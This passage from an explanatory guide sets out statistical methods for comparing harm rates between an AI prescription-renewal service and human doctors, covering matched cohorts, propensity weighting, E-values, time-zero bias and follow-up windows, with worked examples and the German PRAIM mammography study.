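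*Planned Out-of-Hospital Birth and Birth Outcomes* (2015), an earlier Oregon study, found a higher risk. In 2012 and 2013, there were 3.9 deaths around the time of birth per 1,000 planned births outside hospital, compared with 1.8 per 1,000 planned hospital births. Since 2015, Oregon has required midwives who work outside hospitals to hold a licence, which may help explain why the later study, with seven more years of data, found a lower risk.

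In the later Oregon figures, two-thirds of the stillbirths in the planned home and birth-centre group followed a transfer. If the same share of harm to first babies in England had followed a transfer before birth, counting births by where they actually happened would have given about 4.5 harms per 1,000 at home and 6.4 in obstetric units, on unweighted counts. Home would then have looked safer for a first baby. The English share may have been different, but it would not have to be extreme to reverse the result.

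The Birthplace study also shows that grouping women by where they planned to give birth does not remove differences in risk at the start of care. Obstetric units started with harder cases, even though all the women were officially low-risk. Midwives noted a complication at the start of care in labour, such as raised blood pressure, in almost 20% of women in obstetric units and 7% or fewer elsewhere. The researchers had not expected this, and before analysing the outcomes they decided to run a second comparison without these women. For first births, excluding them lowered the harm rate in obstetric units from 5.3 to 3.5 per 1,000, while the rate for planned home births hardly changed, at 9.5. The adjusted odds of harm for planned home births rose from 1.75 to 2.80 times those in obstetric units.

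### Is it fair to count a doctor's mistake against the AI?

If an AI recognises a danger and hands the case over at once with full notes, but the doctor then prescribes the wrong dose, counting by starting pathway still counts the harm against the AI. Its makers could reasonably resent that. A similar problem came up after the Birthplace results. *Birth Place Study vindicates Midwife Units and Homebirth*, by the British maternity campaign group AIMS, welcomed the study but raised the concern that women who transfer from a planned home birth receive very poor care in some places. If so, the hospitals caused part of the harm counted in the home group.

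Critics of intention-to-treat analysis have a related complaint. *Intention-to-treat. What is the question?* describes a hypothetical diet that only half the people assigned to it can follow, though everyone who follows it loses the target five kilograms. If the others lose less than that, the diet's success rate under intention-to-treat analysis is 50%. Someone confident of following the diet would want to know that it worked for everyone who did.

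That argument is a good one about diets, but it applies poorly to AI services. A dieter has some control over whether to persist, whereas a patient who chooses the AI pathway on the renewal website cannot choose to be one of the 72% whom the AI keeps. The risk that matters to that patient therefore includes the chance of a handover and whatever the doctor does next. The same risk matters to a regulator deciding whether to allow the service.

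Counting a harm toward the pathway where the case began is fair as long as the rule applies to both the AI and human pathways. If a family doctor starts a case and refers the patient to a specialist who makes a mistake, that harm must count toward the human pathway. Both counts must also begin at the same point in a request, before anyone has decided whether to pass it on. Including a harm in the AI pathway's total shows that the case began there, but does not settle who was negligent or who should pay.

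The whole-pathway count can also favour AI. Jia and colleagues cite a system that itself reported the scans it classified as normal with high confidence and referred the rest to radiologists. Compared with radiologists working without it, the combination improved sensitivity (the share of disease detected) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) by 1.0%.

An AI that handed over every case immediately would have much the same harm rate as the doctors but would be useless, so reports have to give the handover rate beside the harm rate. The AI's results on the cases it kept are also worth publishing, provided nobody compares them with the doctors' results on all cases. Similarly, *Assessing methods for dealing with treatment switching in randomised controlled trials* recommends always reporting the intention-to-treat result in drug trials, though it notes that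 this result may understate a treatment's effect when patients switch treatments.

### Auditing the handover

Counting harms by starting pathway can show that a service does more harm than doctors, but not why. In the example, the AI pathway had 20 more harms than the human one, with 36 in the cases the AI kept and 84 in those it handed over. Suppose that doctors handling the same requests from the start would have caused 36 harms in the kept cases and 64 in the handed-over ones. Then the AI was as safe as doctors on the cases it kept, and all 20 extra harms arose in the handed-over cases. If doctors would instead have caused 16 and 84, the handovers added no harm, and the AI did more than twice as much harm as doctors on the cases it kept. The service would need better handovers in the first scenario, but in the second it would need to stop keeping cases it can't manage.

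Finding the cause takes a separate audit, in which reviewers follow individual cases from the first message to the outcome. Maternity researchers have done similar work. The Birthplace group called for more detailed analyses of transfers, and *Duration and urgency of transfer in births planned at home* examined transfers in the same cohort, among low-risk women who had planned to give birth at home or in a separate midwifery unit.

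For an AI service, the reviewers would first check whether the handover came in time. A patient on a blood thinner might mention black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, in her second answer. If the AI then asked nine more questions before involving a doctor, the handover was late, even if the doctor acted perfectly. The delay is the time between the first warning sign and the handover, and the AI's transcript should contain both.

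Reviewers would then look at what reached the doctor. A note reading only "renewal request, needs review" would leave out the black stools, and the doctor might miss them through no fault of his own. Jia and colleagues recommend giving clinicians the AI's reasons along with its prediction, so that they can accept, reject or modify the prediction. They also cite evidence that AI suggestions can anchor clinicians to a particular diagnosis. A handover note that described the patient's complaint as "probably indigestion" could do harm in this way, so reviewers need to see the note as the doctor saw it.

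Reviewers should measure the wait after the handover separately. A request may sit in a queue over a weekend while the patient runs out of tablets, which would not have happened if a doctor had taken the request on Friday. The AI handed over the request promptly and the doctor may have acted promptly too, so the fault lies with the clinic or company that provided too few staff. Reviewers can judge the doctor's own decision fairly only after checking all this.

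The audit should include handovers that ended well, for comparison. If 40% of the harmful handovers were late, that is much weaker evidence that lateness caused the harm when 40% of the harmless ones were late too. Reviewers also need to read some of the cases the AI kept, because its worst failure may be not handing over a patient it should have.

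## How does a matched cohort make the comparison fair?

Even when evaluators attribute each harm to the pathway where the patient started, patients who start with an AI may differ from those who start with a doctor. A matched cohort is a group of human-handled cases that evaluators choose because they resembled the AI-handled cases at the start. If the resemblance is close enough, the cohort's harm rate is a good estimate of what the rate would have been if humans had handled the AI's cases.

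### Writing down the trial first

Before matching, evaluators should write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copy each part of it using existing records. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out this method, called target trial emulation, in 2016, but the idea is older. According to *Development of the TrAnsparent ReportinG of observational studies Emulating a Target trial*, researchers proposed imitating experiments with observational data in the mid-20th century, and Robins extended the approach in 1986 to treatments that change over time.

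*Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* lists what the protocol must specify, including who is eligible, how the trial assigns patients and which outcomes it compares. A first draft of the protocol for an AI that renews prescriptions might look like this.

| Part of the protocol | The trial evaluators would like to run | The imitation with records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who ask to renew a listed drug and have had no change of dose for six months | The same rules, applied to requests that doctors handled too |
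| Pathways | The AI starts and hands over when necessary, or a doctor handles the request from the start | The same |
| Assignment | By lot | By the patient's choice; evaluators match on features recorded before the request |
| Time zero | Arrival of the eligible request | The same moment in both pathways |
| Outcome | Emergency visit, hospital admission or death within a fixed period | The same events, from the same hospital and death records |
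| Contrast | Harm rates by starting pathway | The same |

*Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* notes that the only unavoidable difference between such a study and the trial is how patients come to receive one treatment or the other. Evaluators can avoid any other difference. With AI, the easiest mistake is to apply the eligibility rules only to the AI's cases. In the invented service that gave its AI all the low-risk requests, applying the rules to the human-handled cases too would have been enough to show that the AI did worse than people.

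The human cases must also start from renewal requests, not from issued prescriptions. When a doctor refuses a risky renewal, no new prescription is recorded, so a cohort drawn from prescriptions omits the patients who worried the doctor most, while the AI's group still includes the patients it handed over. Finland's records would avoid this problem because evaluators could follow every request from its arrival. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues, 2021) describes a national system in which doctors accept, deny or return each electronic request, and a request lapses if nobody deals with it within eight days.

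Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that "emulation" is too strong a word, because records cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). Without blinding, patients know whether an AI or a doctor handled their request, and those who distrust the AI may be quicker to blame it for a headache. This bias affects hospital admissions less than complaints.

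### What should match in a prescription renewal?

A reasonable specification would match patients on drug and dose, age, long-term diagnoses, number of other medicines, emergency visits in the past year and, where the drug depends on the kidneys, the date and result of the latest kidney test. All of these plausibly affect both the risk of harm and the choice of pathway. For example, a patient who went to the emergency department three times last year is more likely than most to come to harm and to have a doctor already handling the prescriptions.

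Doctors' habits suggest that patients should also be matched on whether they have a regular doctor, a confounder that is easy to miss. Oravainen and colleagues watched five doctors at a Finnish health centre renew prescriptions and held group discussions with seven others. The doctors saw little need to monitor melatonin, antihistamines and paracetamol, which they regarded as harmless. They found renewals easier when they knew the patient or the patient came for regular check-ups, and would then renew even warfarin without asking for a special appointment. Twelve doctors at one centre are a small sample, but people without a regular doctor have more reason to use an AI service and may also be at more risk. Databases rarely record whether a doctor knows a patient, but the number of visits to the same practice over two years is a fair substitute.

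The dispensing records that the AI uses in Utah would cover only part of this specification. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that the records lack, for example, trends in blood pressure and heart rate, and doctors' concerns about whether patients take their medicines. But evaluators can later obtain hospital, laboratory and insurance records that the AI did not use, provided they do so for both groups. They should treat a missing test as its own category, because patients with no kidney test on record may be unusually healthy or may have stopped seeing doctors.

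The specification must use only facts from before the request arrived. Suppose a doctor receives a request, orders a kidney test and finds early kidney disease, while a patient with the same disease whose request goes to the AI is not tested. If evaluators match on every diagnosis in the file, including later ones, they will pair the AI's untested patient with someone whose doctor has just found their kidneys to be healthy. The AI will then look worse than it is, because the disease causes part of the difference in harm. Evaluators also can't match on the patient's answers to the AI's questions, because those come after the request arrives.

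### From exact matching to weighting

Suppose 10,000 eligible requests fall into three types, and patients choose their own pathway. The propensity score, e, is the probability that a case goes to the AI, given its recorded features.

| Requests | To the AI | To people | e | Harms with the AI | Harms with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One medicine | 3,600 | 400 | 0.9 | 18 (0.5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
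| Several medicines | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 24 (1.2%) | 20 (1.0%) |
| Frail patient | 200 | 1,800 | 0.1 | 8 (4.0%) | 54 (3.0%) |
| All | 5,800 | 4,200 | – | 50 (0.86%) | 76 (1.81%) |

The AI is no better than people on any kind of request and is worse on two, but the totals make it look less than half as harmful.

Exact matching pairs each AI case with a human case that has the same recorded features. If evaluators use each case only once, they get 400 pairs with one medicine, 2,000 with several and 200 with frail patients. In these 2,600 pairs, the AI's harm rate is 0.23 percentage points higher than the humans'. But 3,200 of the AI's one-medicine cases have no match, so the result doesn't represent the AI's usual work. Evaluators can keep those cases by using each of the 400 human one-medicine cases nine times, which reduces the difference to 0.10 points. This estimate depends heavily on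 two harms among those 400 patients, which now count as 18 among 3,600. One more harm among the 400 would change the difference from +0.10 to −0.05 points.

Exact matching also fails when the list of features is long. Combining 190 drugs, five age bands, three levels of past emergency visits and six yes-or-no diagnoses gives 182,400 possible combinations, so most AI cases would have no exact match.

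Propensity-score matching reduces the list of recorded features to one number. Evaluators estimate each case's score, usually with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result, and then pair cases with similar scores. A 45-year-old on four medicines and a 70-year-old on one might both score 0.6 and be paired. Among all the cases with that score, the recorded features are distributed in the same way in both pathways, so the groups are comparable even when the paired cases differ. For renewals, it would be sensible to require the same drug within each pair and use the score to match on the other features.

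Weighting keeps every case but counts some more heavily than others. Inverse-probability weighting gives each AI case a weight of 1/e and each human case a weight of 1/(1 − e), so that both groups resemble all 10,000 requests. The AI's estimated added harm is then 0.28 points. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that this method becomes unstable when scores are close to 0 or 1. In the example, each frail patient in the AI pathway counts ten times. If there had by chance been four harms among those 200 patients instead of eight, the estimate would have been −0.12 points, and with twelve it would have been +0.68.

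Some researchers discard cases with extreme scores, but the cut-off can matter a great deal. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, cite an analysis in which keeping only scores between 0.1 and 0.9 removed 90% of the sample. They propose overlap weights instead, which give each AI case a weight of 1 − e and each human case a weight of e. In the example, the AI's three kinds of request then count as 360 (3,600 × 0.1), 1,000 (2,000 × 0.5) and 180 (200 × 0.9). The human cases also count as 360 (400 × 0.9), 1,000 and 180 (1,800 × 0.1), so the two groups have the same case mix. Their harm rates are 1.36% and 1.12%, a difference of 0.25 points before rounding. No case can have a weight above 1, and with the same run of luck among frail patients, the result would vary only between +0.01 and +0.48 points.

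Each method answers a question about different patients, and the answers differ because the AI does more damage among the frail.

| Method | Weight of an AI case | Weight of a human case | Whose effect it estimates | Added harm in the example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting to the AI's cases | 1 | e/(1 − e) | Patients the AI handled | 0.10 |
| Weighting to the human cases | (1 − e)/e | 1 | Patients people handled | 0.52 |
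| Inverse-probability weighting | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | All eligible patients | 0.28 |
| Overlap weighting | 1 − e | e | Patients who could have gone either way | 0.25 |
| One-to-one matching, no reuse | 1 if paired, otherwise 0 | 1 if paired, otherwise 0 | Patients with a partner | 0.23 |

A regulator deciding whether the AI should keep its current work needs the effect on the patients it already handles, which is 0.10 points, but needs the 0.52 figure before extending the AI to everyone else. Overlap weighting usually gives the most precise estimate, but it concentrates on patients whom Lu and colleagues call "on the fence", and a service that sends nearly every stable patient to the AI may have few of them. When the overlap and inverse-probability results differ widely, Lu and colleagues advise researchers to consider how poorly the groups overlap and which patients the decision concerns.

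Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model that predicts harm. To estimate the harm rate if people had handled the AI's cases, evaluators fit a model to the human cases and use it to predict harm in each AI case. They then measure the model's average error in the human cases, weighted to resemble the AI's, and subtract it from the average prediction. Suppose the model predicts the human average, 1.81%, for every case. The weighted human cases have a harm rate of 0.76%, so the model is too high by 1.05 points, and subtracting that error gives 0.76%, the correct figure. If the harm model is right but the propensity scores are wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is still right. Only one of the two models needs to be right, but both will be wrong if they omit the same confounder.

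### Checking the match

After matching or weighting, evaluators need to compare the groups feature by feature. The usual measure is the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the feature's standard deviation. If the AI's patients average 61 years and the doctors' patients 64, with a standard deviation of 12, the standardised difference is 0.25. Many researchers want it below 0.1, which here would mean a gap of less than 1.2 years.

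Two groups can have the same averages and still differ. For example, one might consist of 60-year-olds and the other of equal numbers of 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds. Li and colleagues prove that overlap weights from a logistic regression exactly equalise the average of every feature in the model, so the averages will match even if the model is poor. Evaluators should therefore also compare the spread of each feature and important combinations, such as old age together with a blood thinner. Li and colleagues also suggest sorting cases into ten bands by score and checking that the share of cases that went to the AI in each band matches the predicted share.

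A propensity model that predicts the pathway almost perfectly is a problem, because the two pathways then contain different kinds of patient and few of them can be compared. Evaluators should finish these checks before they look at any outcomes. Otherwise they might keep adjusting the match until they get a result they like.

### When people no longer handle any eligible cases

If a service sends every eligible request to its AI, e is 1 for all of them, the overlap weight of every AI case is zero, and there are no human-handled cases to match with them. Regression software will still produce an estimate by extending the pattern in the high-risk cases to the low-risk ones, but the data can't confirm that the pattern holds there.

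One remedy is to compare the AI's cases with eligible requests from the year before it arrived. The clinic and its patients are largely the same, and collecting the cases only requires applying the rules to old files. However, other things change from year to year. Suppose better guidelines would have reduced the human harm rate from 0.50% to 0.45% without the AI. An AI with a rate of 0.48% would look better than the previous year's doctors but do more harm than doctors would have done. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of 26 studies, raises the same concern about hospitals that compared breast screening before and after they introduced AI, since the radiologists were also learning during that time. Evaluators can look for such trends in the ineligible cases, which people handled throughout.

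Evaluators can take comparison cases from the same months in another region that has not adopted the AI, but its patients, doctors and record-keeping may differ. To check whether this matters, they can compare harm among eligible patients in the two regions in the year before the AI started. If harm was already 20% lower in the region that later adopted it, a 20% difference afterwards is not evidence that the AI reduced harm.

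The best remedy is to have people handle a random share of eligible requests. These cases come from the same place and time as the AI's, and patients did not choose who handled them. But if people handle 5% of 10,000 requests and cause harm in 0.5% of those, evaluators can expect only two or three harms, far too few for a reliable rate. Some patients also lose whatever speed or convenience the AI offers. The random share is still worth keeping from the first day because nobody can create it afterwards, and evaluators can supplement it with earlier cases while the numbers are small.

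Comparable cases are easier to find when patients choose the service themselves, as in Utah, because ordinary clinics there still renew the same drugs for similar people. The harder task is to account for why some patients chose the AI.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

This kind of selection arose on a large scale in PRAIM, a German study of breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women examined at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and if either found them suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall her for more tests.

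For each examination, the radiologists could use their ordinary software or a viewer with AI from the company Vara. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" and alerted radiologists when they cleared an examination it had scored as highly suspicious. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group. Radiologists read every examination, with or without help from AI, so PRAIM did not test an AI working alone.

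The "normal" tag appeared in the radiologists' worklist before they chose their software. Some of them read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because the ordinary software had a better zoom and made conferences with colleagues easier. The researchers had not expected this, and had to change their analysis plan after learning of it in feedback sessions during data collection.

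As a result, 59.4% of the AI group had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group. Radiologists found cancer in about 0.17 per 1,000 examinations with the tag and 14.2 per 1,000 without it. If those rates had applied equally in both groups, radiologists would have found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the control group, purely because of the difference in tags. A higher detection rate is usually better in screening, so having more of the easier cases made the AI look worse.

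Eisemann and colleagues used a diagram of likely causes to choose two confounders, the AI's tag and the set of radiologists who read the examination. They could adjust for the tag because the software had computed it for all the women, including those whose radiologists never saw it. They estimated propensity scores from these two features and used overlap weights, since some sets of radiologists almost always used the AI viewer and others hardly ever did. Of the methods they tried in a simulation, only this one removed the bias and was precise enough.

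| Measure | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Weighting more than doubled the AI group's advantage in detection, from about 8% to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The AI group had 16% more recalls before weighting and 2.5% fewer after it, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. The tags can't explain this reversal, because the AI group had more normal-tagged examinations and so should have had fewer recalls before weighting. Most of the reversal presumably comes from the radiologists, some of whom recall many women whatever software they use.

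The detection result changed little in several other analyses. Adding age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist left it at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of sets gave 19.0%. Comparing women within each combination of tag and radiologists, without weights, gave similar results. This last result is reassuring because a logistic regression can balance the tags and the radiologists separately but leave their combinations unbalanced.

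*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* rates the certainty of PRAIM and four similar studies as very low, because radiologists who chose to use AI may differ in experience or workload from those who did not. This criticism only partly applies to PRAIM, since most radiologists contributed to both groups and the weights balance the sets of readers. But the weights cannot correct for day-to-day changes in the same radiologist. Someone who used the AI viewer on quiet mornings and the ordinary software when rushed would have found more cancers with AI even if the AI had no effect.

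The review also argues that the non-randomised studies report larger gains than the trials, which suggests bias. The pooled gains are 22% and 13% respectively, but the review advises against using the 13% figure. MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,915 women, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a gain of 29%. PRAIM's estimate is lower, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so the trial supports PRAIM's result on detection.

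The significance of the extra cancers is less certain. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Some of the study's researchers also work for Vara.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15.0% fewer recalls, but the AI group would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. This is the closest PRAIM comes to an AI that decides routine cases alone, but the results are calculated from examinations that radiologists did read.

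### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Matching and weighting can balance only the factors that someone recorded. Suppose some patients have a daughter who sorts their tablets, which makes them less likely to take the wrong dose. She may also find the AI service online, which makes them more likely to use it. No database records her help, so the AI would get credit for errors she prevented, even if the patients were closely matched on age, drug and diagnosis.

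A negative control outcome, which the pathway cannot affect but the suspected confounder can, may reveal such a problem. Most patients who ask for a renewal still have some tablets left, so hospital admissions on the day after the request can hardly be due to the renewal. If the AI's matched patients have 30% fewer of those admissions too, they were probably healthier from the start. Appendicitis would be a poor choice of outcome because having help with tablets probably doesn't affect it, so similar rates in both groups would not rule out that confounder.

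PRAIM also checked for confounding by repeating its analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The placebo's apparent effect on detection was 0.8%, close to the expected zero. The researchers concluded that no confounding remained, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias two-thirds the size of the AI's reported effect.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. Suppose a confounder is a times as common in one pathway as in the other and multiplies the risk of harm by b. The most it can distort the ratio of the two harm rates is by a factor of ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a and b to the same value, E, and asking when that factor equals the observed risk ratio, RR, gives

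E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

The formula requires a ratio above 1, so evaluators invert smaller ones. If a matched comparison finds that the AI's harm rate is 0.7 times the human rate, they use 1/0.7, or 1.43, and the E-value is 1.43 + √(1.43 × 0.43), about 2.2. A hidden feature could account for the AI's whole advantage if, after adjusting for everything in the match, it were at least 2.2 times as common among the doctors' patients and multiplied the risk of harm by at least 2.2. If one of these figures were lower, the other would have to be higher, but neither could be below 1.43.

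Those are minimum requirements, and a confounder that affects few patients would have to be much stronger. Suppose 22% of the doctors' patients have the hidden feature and 10% of the AI's do, again a ratio of 2.2. The feature would then have to multiply the risk of harm by about 6.6 to explain the result.

Evaluators should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval around 0.7 runs from 0.52 to 0.94, that E-value is only about 1.3, so a fairly weak confounder could make the AI's advantage indistinguishable from chance.

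Whether 2.2 is reassuring depends on how strong the known confounders are. If a past emergency visit is 1.5 times as common among the doctors' patients and doubles the risk, a hidden feature of the same strength could distort the ratio by a factor of at most 1.2. The true ratio would then be no higher than 0.84, still in the AI's favour. But if evaluators could match only on dispensing records, they would have left out kidney function, recent diagnoses and regular contact with a doctor, which together could easily be strong enough to explain the AI's apparent advantage.

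For PRAIM's 17.6% gain in detection, the same formula gives a modest E-value of about 1.6, or 1.3 at the lower end of the confidence interval. The selection the researchers documented sent the more suspicious examinations to the control group, so any similar habit they missed would probably have hidden part of the AI's benefit. But if radiologists tended to use the AI viewer when less hurried, that would exaggerate the benefit, and the tendency would not have to be very strong to explain the gain.

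## How long, and in how many cases, must harm be looked for?

A matched cohort gives evaluators two similar groups of patients, but the evaluators still have to choose when to start counting harm, when to stop, and how many cases to collect. A poor choice can make an AI service look safer than it is, even if the match is perfect.

### When does counting start?

Time zero is the moment from which outcomes count. It is obvious in a randomised trial, because researchers confirm that a patient is eligible, assign the treatment and begin follow-up at almost the same time. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies using the target*, explain that these steps do not automatically coincide in ordinary records, so researchers have to align them afterwards. Researchers often fail to do so, and Hansford and colleagues cite a survey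 of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

This error is easy to make with prescription renewals. A company's software logs completed renewals, so the company may count harm from completion, while a clinic's files begin with the request. Suppose the AI and the doctors each receive 10,000 requests, and 100 patients in each group come to harm within 90 days. In each group, 20 of them are harmed before the renewal is complete, perhaps because they run out of tablets while waiting for a doctor's review. If the AI's cases are counted from completion, 80 harms remain among 9,980 patients, or 0.8%, against 1.0% for the doctors, whose cases are counted from the request. The AI's harm rate appears a fifth lower, although the two pathways are equally safe.

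Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The "immortal" time is the wait before completion, because patients enter the AI's record only if they get through that wait unharmed.

The bias can grow when requests move between pathways. Suppose a clinic puts 10,000 requests in its doctors' queue, and 1% of patients come to harm each week. After a week, 100 patients have come to harm, and the clinic moves 3,000 of the others to an AI. In the second week, 30 of those 3,000 come to harm, which is still 1%. An evaluator then follows the AI's patients from the move and the doctors' patients from the request, and leaves the 3,000 out of the doctors' group. The doctors' first week now has 100 harms among 7,000 patients, or 1.43%, so the AI's rate looks 30% lower. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (Morita, Matsuura and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that, when a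 treatment has no effect and the risk is constant, the apparent reduction equals the share of patients who switch.

Counting the waiting time itself as time under treatment is usually worse. Morita and colleagues tried this on the records of 148,118 Japanese patients taking statins, 3,366 of whom later added a fibrate, another drug for blood fats. When they followed everyone from entry to the study, fibrates seemed to prevent heart attacks and strokes, with a hazard ratio (the ratio of event rates) of 0.83. They then matched each patient who started a fibrate with one who had gone equally long without it, and followed both from that day. The ratio rose to 1.18, an apparent harm. Starting follow-up at the first dose for fibrate users and at entry for everyone else gave 1.13, close to the result of the correct, matched analysis, probably because so few patients added a fibrate.

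For a renewal service, the best time zero in both pathways is usually when the eligible request arrives. If a clinic moves waiting requests to its AI, evaluators can match each one with a request that has waited just as long and start follow-up for both on the day of the move.

### Patients who come back

People on long-term medicines renew them repeatedly, so an AI service soon has many returning users. Patients who came to harm after an earlier renewal are less likely to be among them, because they may be in hospital, have switched drugs or no longer trust the service.

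Suppose 10,000 patients start using the AI, and 500 of them can no longer take their drug safely. At each renewal, a fifth of the patients remaining in this group and 0.5% of everyone else come to harm and stop using the AI. The harm rate falls from about 1.5% at the first renewal to 1.0% at the fourth, even though the AI has not improved. The rate across all four renewals is 1.2%. If the doctors' record contains only first renewals for similar patients, with a harm rate of 1.5%, the AI looks about a sixth safer than the doctors.

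Drug researchers call this prevalent user bias, and it once misled them about hormone therapy after the menopause. An observational study found less heart disease among women already taking hormones than among women who were not. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among women assigned to start the therapy. Hansford and colleagues recount that other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who were starting hormones with women who were not, and also found an increased risk. The original comparison had left out many women who had already come to harm.

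The usual remedy is to study only new users. For renewals, this must mean people new to the pathway, since everyone who requests a renewal has already taken the drug. Evaluators can start with each patient's first eligible request in the study period and exclude anyone who used the AI during the year before.

Evaluators also need to check how long patients have been with their doctors. A family practice may have renewed the same tablets for a decade, and patients harmed by the renewals may have left long ago. Comparing the patients who remain with an AI's first customers could make the AI look more dangerous than it is. Matching patients by years on the drug helps, but a practice's long-standing patients will still differ from newcomers in some ways.

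Using only first requests discards a lot of data. Hansford and colleagues describe an alternative in which researchers treat each week or month as the start of a new trial, include everyone eligible at that point, and pool the results. An earlier study reported an odds ratio of 0.23 for lung cancer among long-term statin users, an implausibly large benefit. Other researchers used a sequence of such trials, classified patients using only the information available at each starting point, and found no effect of statins on cancer (hazard ratio 1.02).

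### When does counting stop?

Some harm from a bad renewal, such as bleeding on a blood thinner, appears within days. Other harm takes months to appear. For example, a patient on metformin whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well for a long time after a renewal that should have waited for a blood test.

In the next example, ordinary causes harm 0.2% of patients in each pathway every 30 days. The AI also misses some laboratory monitoring, which harms another 0.3% of its patients at an even rate between days 60 and 180.

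| Outcome window | Harmed, human pathway | Harmed, AI pathway | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90 days | 0.60% | 0.675% | 0.075 | 1.13 |
| 180 days | 1.20% | 1.50% | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| 360 days | 2.40% | 2.70% | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| 720 days | 4.80% | 5.10% | 0.30 | 1.06 |

A 30-day window contains none of the excess, however many patients the evaluators study, and a 90-day window contains a quarter of it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious incidents after about three months, when even the pilot's first patients were halfway through a 180-day window.

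After 180 days the difference stops growing, but harm from other causes keeps accumulating, so the ratio shrinks towards 1. By then most patients will have received care from other people. An AI user may have seen two specialists and changed drugs, while a patient who started with a doctor may have moved to the AI. A two-year comparison by starting pathway is still valid, but it is of little use for judging the original renewal.

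A short window can also make the AI look more harmful than it is. If the AI asks good questions, it may send a patient with black stools to the emergency department on the day of the request, while a hurried doctor's patient may arrive three weeks later and much sicker. Within a seven-day window, only the AI's patient counts as harmed. A randomised trial of a blood test for many cancers had a similar problem. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* reports more stage III cancers in the group that had the test, but suggests that similar cancers may still be growing unnoticed in the other group and could appear later, at stage III or IV.

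Evaluators should choose several follow-up periods before they see any outcomes, and say which one will give the main result, so that a company can't report whichever period suits it. For prescription renewals, 30, 90, 180 and 360 days would be sensible, with 180 days as the main period because it covers two 90-day prescriptions.

They should also publish cumulative incidence curves, which plot the share of patients who have come to harm by each day after time zero. In the example, the two curves would coincide for 60 days, move apart until day 180 and then run parallel. Readers could then see roughly when the AI's extra harm arises, which would help in finding its cause.

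Both pathways need the same sources of outcome data throughout the window. If data on the AI's harms comes from complaints to the company and data on the doctors' harms comes from hospital records, the rates will not be comparable even if the window is the right length.

### Patients who disappear from the records

Some patients move to another state or change insurer before the follow-up window ends. Counting them as unharmed favours whichever pathway loses more patients this way, which could easily be an online service with no ongoing relationship with its customers.

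Suppose both pathways harm 1.2% of patients over 180 days, at a steady rate, but 3,000 of the AI's 10,000 patients disappear from the records on day 60. Evaluators would find 40 harms before that day and 56 afterward among the remaining 7,000. That is 96 harms, or 0.96%, so the AI would look 20% safer than the doctors.

The solution is to calculate the risk in each period only among patients still under observation. The risk is then 0.4% for the first 60 days and 0.8% (56 in 7,000) for the rest, which add up to the correct 1.2%. A properly calculated cumulative incidence curve does the same thing day by day.

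This works if the patients who left faced the same risk as those who stayed. If their risk after day 60 was twice as high, the true rate was 1.44%. Evaluators can correct for recorded differences by giving more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those who left. For example, if half the patients over 75 left, each one who remains counts twice. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons for leaving, so evaluators should report how many patients each pathway lost and test whether doubling those patients' risk would change the conclusion.

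Dropping everyone with incomplete records can also cause bias. Hansford and colleagues criticise a study comparing two knee replacement operations that included only patients who supplied follow-up data 12 months after surgery. Patients in persistent pain may be more or less likely to reply, and their knees also work less well. If reply rates differ between the two operations, the comparison will be biased.

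Patients who die need to be counted differently from patients who move away. If evaluators counted only hospital admissions, a pathway in which more patients died at home could appear safer, because patients who have died can't be admitted. Counting death as a harm avoids this. In a study of a single harm, such as bleeding, patients who die of something else should stay in the denominator as people who can no longer bleed. Treating them like patients who moved away would overstate the share who ever have a bleed.

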